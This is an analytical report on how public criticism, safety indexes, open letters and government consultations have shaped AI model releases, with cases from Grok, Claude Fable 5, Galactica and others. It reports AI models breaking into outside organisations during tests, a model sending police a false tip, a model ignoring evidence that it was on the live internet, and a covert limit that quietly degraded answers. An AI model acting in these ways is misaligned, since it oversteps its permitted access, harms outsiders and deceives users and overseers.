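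Meta withdrew the free demo of Galactica after public criticism. Anyone could get the model to write a false article in seconds, and Meta lost little by taking the demo down. But Meta left the published weights available, so the criticism ended only the easiest way to use the model. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also tended to invent references, and kept it online. Much of the difference is probably because Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where invented references do the most damage.

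### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic gave way almost as quickly over a restriction on Claude Fable 5. On the day the model launched, readers of its 319-page system card found that it would deliberately, and without telling the user, give weaker answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The model's hacking and biology safeguards, by contrast, showed a notice. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

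The critics included people who often disagree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a tool for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also complained.

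About a day after the criticism began, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible. Its developer account announced on June 11 that flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time (WinBuzzer, 2026). This is unusually good evidence that the criticism influenced the decision, because Anthropic had disclosed and defended the hidden version and cited no new test result when it changed the policy.

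Anthropic kept the limit itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of refusals. The notice also has a safety drawback, because someone trying to get around the limit can use it to learn when to reword a request.

Anthropic had disclosed the limit, so nobody had to test the model to find it. Without the disclosure, users might have taken months to notice slightly worse answers to a tiny share of requests. Criticism of disclosed limits can lead companies to disclose less. But a company caught concealing such a limit would presumably face a much angrier reaction.

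### Fewer blocked biology questions

It is much harder to say what outsiders contributed to the change in Fable 5's biology safeguards, which took two months. Anthropic launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, including many about lab results or symptoms. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. On August 7 the company announced that a new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

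Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes, and then retrained the classifier. Anthropic doesn't name the experts or say which of their suggestions it took. It also doesn't credit the users who had complained in public, though it invites users to keep sending feedback.

Anthropic had also planned to loosen these safeguards from the start. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune on launch day that it was already working on blocking fewer harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, also publicly criticized the safeguards, calling them "a little too trigger-happy". Outside experts may well have influenced which requests Anthropic kept blocking, and public complaints may have sped up the change. But the company would very probably have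 loosened the classifier without either.

The change mainly helps patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. It intends to serve professional researchers through trusted access instead. A biologist whose question is blocked can easily show that the block is a nuisance, but it is harder to show that removing it would be safe.

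### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to undress the person. On December 31, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Researchers could count the images because Grok replied in public.

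Complaints had reached the international press by January 3, when Grok's account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Because the post came from the chatbot's account, it is weak evidence of what the company was doing. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026). By about then, France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were also investigating, according to TechSpot.

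X first limited Grok's image tool to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). The tool produced far fewer images after that, but Futurism reported that subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

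Four outside counts describe the scale of the problem:

| Who counted | Material | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, December 25 to January 1 | 53% with people in "minimal attire"; 2% with people who looked 18 or younger | Early January |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | A 24-hour analysis | 85% of Grok's images sexualised | By about January 7 |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 images, January 1 to 7 | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million in nine days | January 22 |
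| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Random sample of 20,000 images, December 29 to January 8 | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days | January 22 |

The first row comes from Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The two most quoted counts, in the last two rows, cannot have caused X's restrictions because they came out more than a week after the second restriction. The earlier counts could have contributed. But Ofcom cited only "reports" when it opened its investigation, and journalists and victims were publishing examples at the same time, so it is impossible to separate the researchers' effect from that of the journalists and victims.

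The public outcry and the regulators together very probably caused the restrictions. X had a commercial reason to leave Grok unrestricted. On January 6, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history. X had also blamed its users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, which gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, before counting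 any classification mistakes.

According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as revealing clothing and did not look at the original photos or the prompts, so it could not tell who had consented. The *New York Times* counted only images of women and checked a selection by hand, which helps explain its lower figure. Later accounts have sometimes dropped these caveats. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate of sexualised images, not a minimum count of illegal ones. These errors don't weaken the case for acting, because even the low end of the range would be an enormous failure.

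Publishing such counts can also be risky. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

X's remedy mainly covered what the public could see. Its ban on putting real people in revealing clothing applied worldwide to Grok's account on X. Outside that account, Grok was to refuse such images only where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. On X, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on January 15. Some images stayed available through direct links after X removed the posts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*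 (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented.

Regulators have been slower than X. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service creates illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover most images a chatbot makes for one user in private. Its case against X could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed that case to illegal content, but it had still made no finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

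The most lasting result may be a new EU law, which took effect in early December 2026 and bans AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok. The law applies to every company's tools, including those that no researcher has examined. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the ones it had.

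### Grading companies in public

Outsiders can also criticise a company's overall conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades nine AI companies from A+ to F in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute says in the two-page summary that the Index aims to create "reputational pressure".

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They used public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on a scale where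 an A is worth 4, a B 3 and so on.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

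The last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The 2026 text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, but OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the C in the institute's table is correct.

The institute publishes its evidence and names the reviewers, so companies and readers can check the facts behind a grade. They can't reproduce the grade, because each reviewer sets their own weights and the reviewers' individual grades are confidential. Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute's aims more than safe conduct. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's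 concerns about advanced AI.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open weights, which let customers add safety controls suited to their own use. This criticism is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops users from training the safeguards away. But reviewers also marked Mistral down for not publishing a safety framework, which it could do while keeping its weights open. After the previous edition, Google DeepMind and OpenAI defended their safety work in general terms, while xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

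There is little evidence that the grades affect release decisions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' growing participation showed they cared. He has an interest in saying so, and he did not name a release that had changed. xAI also stopped answering the survey this year. Most scores have risen slightly since July 2025, but the indicators and the panel have also changed, so a difference as small as Anthropic's 0.02 is not meaningful. Over the same period, according to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

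A low grade lacks most of what made the criticism of Galactica and Grok effective. Users can't see the harm for themselves, and a company can't fix a D in existential safety by adding a notice. The grades are also poorly timed to influence a particular launch. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and published its grades in July.

The survey may be more useful than the grades. In its answers, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use begins. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI makes this change by asking the same question in the next survey.

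## Open letters

An open letter puts many people's names behind one public demand. The organisers do not need access to a model or a contract with its developer, and they can ask a company to change its future conduct as well as a product already on sale. The best-known letters about AI since 2023 have attracted many signatures, but companies and governments have rarely done what the signatories wanted. When a company did act, it had often started before the letter appeared.

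### The parts of a letter

A request is easiest to judge when it goes to someone who can grant it, describes an observable action, and has a deadline. In June 2026, the security professionals who wanted Claude Fable 5 back addressed their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to two named officials, one of whom, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, had imposed the controls. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement is much vaguer. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". They did not say who should impose the prohibition or who would decide that scientists agreed.

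Readers also need to know what evidence the signatories have seen. Almost none of those who signed the Fable 5 letter had read the Amazon report that led to the shutdown.

Signature counts mean little without a date, because people keep signing after publication. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, had 1,134 signatories when it came out on July 28, according to akrolsmir's copy of the statement (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) had more than 200 when it appeared on October 13, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, and 499 six days later, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

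| Letter | Addressed to | Request | Time limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, starting at once | No lab paused |
| Mozilla statement, October 2023 | Mainly governments | Treat openness as a way to make AI safer | None | No release decision clearly linked to it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody named | Prohibit superintelligence | Until scientists and the public agree | No prohibition |
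| Fable 5 letter, June 2026 | Two US officials | Lift the export controls | None | The government lifted them 16 days later, after talks with Anthropic |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Developers, testers and governments | Keep hacking-capable models offline by default and report escapes | "Immediately" for containment | Anthropic had already taken its evaluations offline |

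### Asking for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, and no lab paused. According to Lawfare, no lab could be confident the others would stop too, and each might decide to keep going because it thought itself more careful than its competitors. Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

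Signatories of the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, in a way that everyone could check. They did not ask labs to halt releases, so even complete success would have left GPT-4 on sale and delayed only its successors.

By 2025 the institute was asking for a prohibition instead. CyberScoop reports that the organisers thought the issue had become more urgent and cited polls showing public scepticism about superintelligence. A ban addresses the labs' mistrust of one another better than a voluntary pause does, because a law would bind all of them, at least within one country. But only governments can impose a ban, and NDTV reports that the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could slow innovation.

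### Asking for openness or access

Other letters have pushed for wider release. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in October 2023, just before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. The signatories accepted that people can misuse open models, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They did not ask any company to release a particular model, and Meta had already published the weights of its Llama 2 model that July. The statement may have helped discourage governments from restricting open weights, but it is very hard to show that it was the reason they did not pass a particular law.

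A letter in July 2026 again defended open weights, citing the long tradition of building on existing technologies. Anthropic did not sign it. Willison notes that the company published its own position three days later, warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks but also saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The letter seems to have prompted Anthropic to say this publicly, and critics can now quote the statement if the company ever supports a ban.

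In August 2026 a group of companies asked AI labs to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, to help them prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Some signatories could have shared their own models in this way, as Anthropic had begun to do through Project Glasswing. The signatories also wanted governments to help fund cyberdefence, which CrowdStrike sells.

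### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this work.

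The signatories are outside researchers only in relation to other companies' models. Some of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, make the decisions at their own companies. Critics therefore complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports. They also accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China and seeking rules that would favour their own companies. The signatories answer the first complaint in the letter, where they argue that a company that stops alone falls behind while the others carry on. That is a fair account of why the 2023 pause failed, but a company can still take smaller precautions by itself.

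Much of the support for the frontier lab employees' open letter came from its careful wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who backs the letter's request, explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without wanting a slowdown now, because the drafters asked only for preparation. The drafters also chose "pace" over "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers.

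The signatures are therefore weak evidence on whether anyone should slow down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

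Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list, 267 were anonymous. Anonymity lets employees sign without fear of their employers, but readers have to take the organisers' word that these people exist and work where they say they do.

Many of the signatories work on unreleased models, so they have evidence that few outsiders can see, but they put none of it in the statement. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the signatories' claims from outside in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up improvements in AI capabilities or create severe risks. They were also unsure that the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks. They still recommended preparing, and turned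 the signatories' one general request into 23 specific proposals.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had to interpret the statement's request before building on it. Their *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed, in a given country or internationally, and suggests that US regulation may be a good place to start. These proposals are the clearest sign that the statement influenced anyone, although they are addressed to governments and have not yet changed a model release.

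OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories had addressed their request to the government, which sent mixed signals. In September President Trump said that the dangers AI executives were describing "won't happen", according to The Indian Express's *Let AI safety catch up*. That month six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal means of enforcement, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is the closest match to the international effort the signatories wanted, but it would only pass on warnings, and nothing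 on record connects it to their statement.

### Whether the letter slowed any training

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in August and September that they had paused some training, and the break-ins explain the pauses better than the letter does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. Some people in the industry credited the letter, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one popular commentator who asked whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story".

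Nolan writes that the wave of incidents that prompted the pauses also prompted the letter. The letter and the pauses would therefore have come close together even if neither had affected the other. When Anthropic announced its pause, it mentioned the letter only to promise to say more about coordinated pacing in the coming weeks.

Amodei's announcement of November 30 is a harder case, because he had signed the letter and used its title as a heading for the passage about the delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said the company did this to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that no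 safety or security incident had caused the delay.

Neither reason depends on the letter. Its signatories wanted the government to help develop tools so that companies could slow down together, whereas Amodei delayed his own model without such tools. In June, before the letter, Anthropic had argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Downes (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the Hugging Face breach motivated Amodei to call for a slower pace in an essay that September.

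Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found the delay in the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 for its stock market listing, where the company said it had put off pretraining for "more than a month" to strengthen its defences against theft of the weights. That was three months after the letter, so the letter could have contributed. Amodei may have worried less about being the only one to slow down because senior people at rival companies publicly supported pacing. But he had held similar views before he signed, and the delay would probably have happened without the letter, which may have had more effect on how he presented it.

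The delay may also have achieved little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI progress accelerated, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group was always likely to find six weeks inadequate because it wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. Amodei calls the delay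 "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, because six weeks can use up much of Anthropic's lead over competitors and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

Outsiders also can't check the delay directly. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors in one takes a legal risk.

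### The October letter on containment

The October letter came from academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. They recommended that organisations working with models capable of hacking contain them much more securely and, at first, keep them disconnected from the internet by default. They also wanted an international body to set standards for safely giving such models more access. Companies would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

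The 2026 incidents support the recommendation on reporting. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, according to InfoCom. The incidents also show how testing without an internet connection could have kept a model's mistake from harming outsiders. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was on the live internet.

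However, a test without internet access may miss what a model does on a live network, which is why UK AISI had allowed access in its own tests. A model may also detect more easily that it is being tested if the internet is simulated. The signatories acknowledged the first problem by asking for standards that would eventually allow internet connections during tests.

The letter is somewhat unclear about which models should stay offline. News reports described a demand for offline testing, but the recommendation also covers organisations "deploying" such models. Taken literally, it would stop a company from offering a model like Fable 5 over the internet at all, a far larger restriction than offline testing. A company could honestly claim to follow the letter while doing much less than some signatories intended.

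Anthropic had already moved towards what the signatories wanted. By early September it had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. On October 9, four days before the letter, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) describes one case in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company took two months to notice. Anthropic may have heard that a letter was coming, since the organisers had collected more than 200 names by the first day, but the false tip and similar incidents are enough to explain these restrictions.

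The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters on October 9 that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, but she also spoke too early to be answering the letter. The promise in November's Paris Call to share alerts about serious incidents resembles part of what the signatories had asked for, but there is no evidence that the letter led to it.

### For and against open letters

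The best argument for open letters is that people often hold back until they know others agree. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, wrote that he signed "Pacing the Frontier" partly because it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning everyone knows that everyone else knows. This matters when each lab would slow down only if it expected the others to, as in 2023. Before July 2026, an employee worried about the pace of AI might have assumed that senior people at competing companies disagreed, but after that the employee could see their names on the letter.

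A letter can also make it politically easier for officials to act. A member of Congress who questions a cabinet secretary's decision is in a stronger position when many security professionals agree. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June 2026 raised the main point of the Fable 5 letter, though they might have thought of it themselves.

A long list of signatories can make experts seem to agree more than they do, because it leaves out those who refused. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA. His view may still be close to that of the signatories, who also wrote that the incidents could be seen as a lapse in ordinary cybersecurity. Organisers could make a list more informative by publishing how many people they asked and how many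 declined.

Signing also usually takes only a few minutes and commits nobody to do anything, and employees run less risk when their company endorses the letter the same day. The 267 anonymous signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" presumably still saw some risk in signing. A chief executive who signs can follow through by changing what the company does, as Amodei did to a limited extent. Most outside scientists can't do this, and the October signatories had to rely largely on what the companies had disclosed about their own failures.

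Signatories also do not have to answer for a bad demand. If the labs had paused in 2023 and the pause had mainly helped a less careful competitor, no signatory would have had to explain or correct the mistake. Groups such as METR publish their methods, and later tests can prove their findings wrong, but many letters make no claim precise enough to test. The October signatories did predict that without immediate changes such incidents would continue, and that future ones would be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure, but they set no date by which to judge the prediction.

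## Public consultation and expert advice on release rules

Researchers who want to affect many releases at once can advise the governments that write the rules. Officials seek this advice by inviting public comments, appointing experts to draft a text, consulting standing committees or commissioning a report. Advising governments is slower than testing a model or posting a jailbreak, but one sentence in a law or code can apply to every large developer for years.

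In a public consultation, an agency usually publishes its questions and a deadline, posts the replies, and writes a report or draft that draws on them. It may then ask for comments on the draft. Legislators or senior officials decide what to adopt and can ignore all of it, so a commenter can strongly influence a report without affecting the law.

### The US consultation on open weights

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and to recommend how the government should treat them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, did this work. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened the consultation on February 26, and people had 30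 days to reply. The agency asked how it should define "open", how the risks of published weights compare with those of private ones, and what the government could do about them. It received more than 300 comments from trade associations, nonprofits, academics, individuals, and developers such as Meta and OpenAI.

NTIA published its report that July. It considered three approaches: restricting published weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

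The decision depended on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. For example, an open model that can write a convincing scam email adds little risk if criminals can already write one with a closed model. Academics, several of them at Stanford and Princeton, had proposed a way to assess marginal risk the same month that NTIA asked for comments. NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but left open the option of restricting some future classes of model. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the monitoring NTIA had in mind included compelling developers to accept audits and make disclosures "if appropriate".

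NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might produce the evidence for a restriction only after models with the dangerous capability had been released. Nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction at that point would protect people only from later models. Monitoring works better if closed models reach each dangerous capability first, because officials then get some warning before an open model catches up. But the security professionals who defended Claude Fable 5 in 2026 put the best Chinese open models only months behind the American ones, and NTIA had taken nine months after Biden's order to produce its report. A US restriction also would not bind Chinese developers.

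NTIA's recommendation outlasted the order that led to it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. President Trump revoked Biden's order that month, and the department announced in May that it would drop the rule. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open weights, which is closer to NTIA's third option than to its second. The government first limited frontier models in June 2026, choosing two whose weights Anthropic had never published. Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, stayed available for download.

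It is hard to credit the commenters with this outcome, because the government had no restrictions in force, had published no plan for any, and would most likely have left open weights alone without a consultation. The outsiders' clearer contribution was the marginal risk test, which reappeared a year later in California's report on AI policy. That report's lead writers included one of the academics behind the 2024 proposal. The "capability gain" axis in Anthropic's jailbreak scale also closely resembles marginal risk.

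### California's report and Senate Bill 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and hire auditors. He then asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. Their group released a draft in March 2025 and invited comments through a feedback form. In the final version, published in June, Bommasani and colleagues named 24 reviewers and included a section on the criticism they received and the changes they made, so readers can see how comments affected the text more easily than in most consultations.

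The authors started from the "evidence dilemma" described in an international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. If a state acts early on weak evidence, its rules may turn out to be useless, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may come first. They proposed rules that would produce evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. They also argued that a government need not wait for harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. Their historical examples included tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public.

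NTIA had also found the evidence thin, but it mostly left the government to collect more. The California report wanted the law to make companies disclose it. Events during the review gave this proposal some support. Between the draft and the final report, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and the public learned of this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

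Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers much of what the authors had recommended, but it is weakest on outside researchers:

| Recommendation, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices | Adopted. Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Mostly adopted. It covers employees who work on the most serious risks, but not contractors |
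| Reporting of harmful incidents | Adopted for critical incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office, and members of the public can report too |
| Evaluation by third parties | Not required. Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Safe harbor for outside evaluators | Not adopted |
| Thresholds that officials can adapt | Partly adopted. A state agency recommends changes each year, but legislators have to make them |

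An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The thresholds may also become outdated. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of performance. A future model could therefore be more dangerous than today's and still fall below the threshold.

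The history of SB 53 is unusually good evidence that a report influenced a law. When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added provisions for published frameworks and incident reports, and cited the report as his basis. The ideas weren't new, since Wiener had put versions of them in SB 1047, which he also wrote. The report's main contribution was probably political, because it gave the governor narrower measures, from experts he had chosen, that he could sign a year after rejecting the broader ones in SB 1047.

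California's SB 53 gives outside researchers a written promise from the company that they can check its conduct against, and a state office they can write to if they think a critical incident has occurred. The law does not let the state block a release, and it adds no protection from lawsuits for researchers who test a model without permission.

### How experts drafted the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate misuse, reduce serious risks and report incidents. It leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice, which the European Commission asked independent experts to draft. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultation. The experts released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on July 10, more than two months after the Act's deadline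 and just over three weeks before the duties took effect.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories and stresses that the code does not replace the law. But the Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. A signatory that ignored the code would need another way to show compliance.

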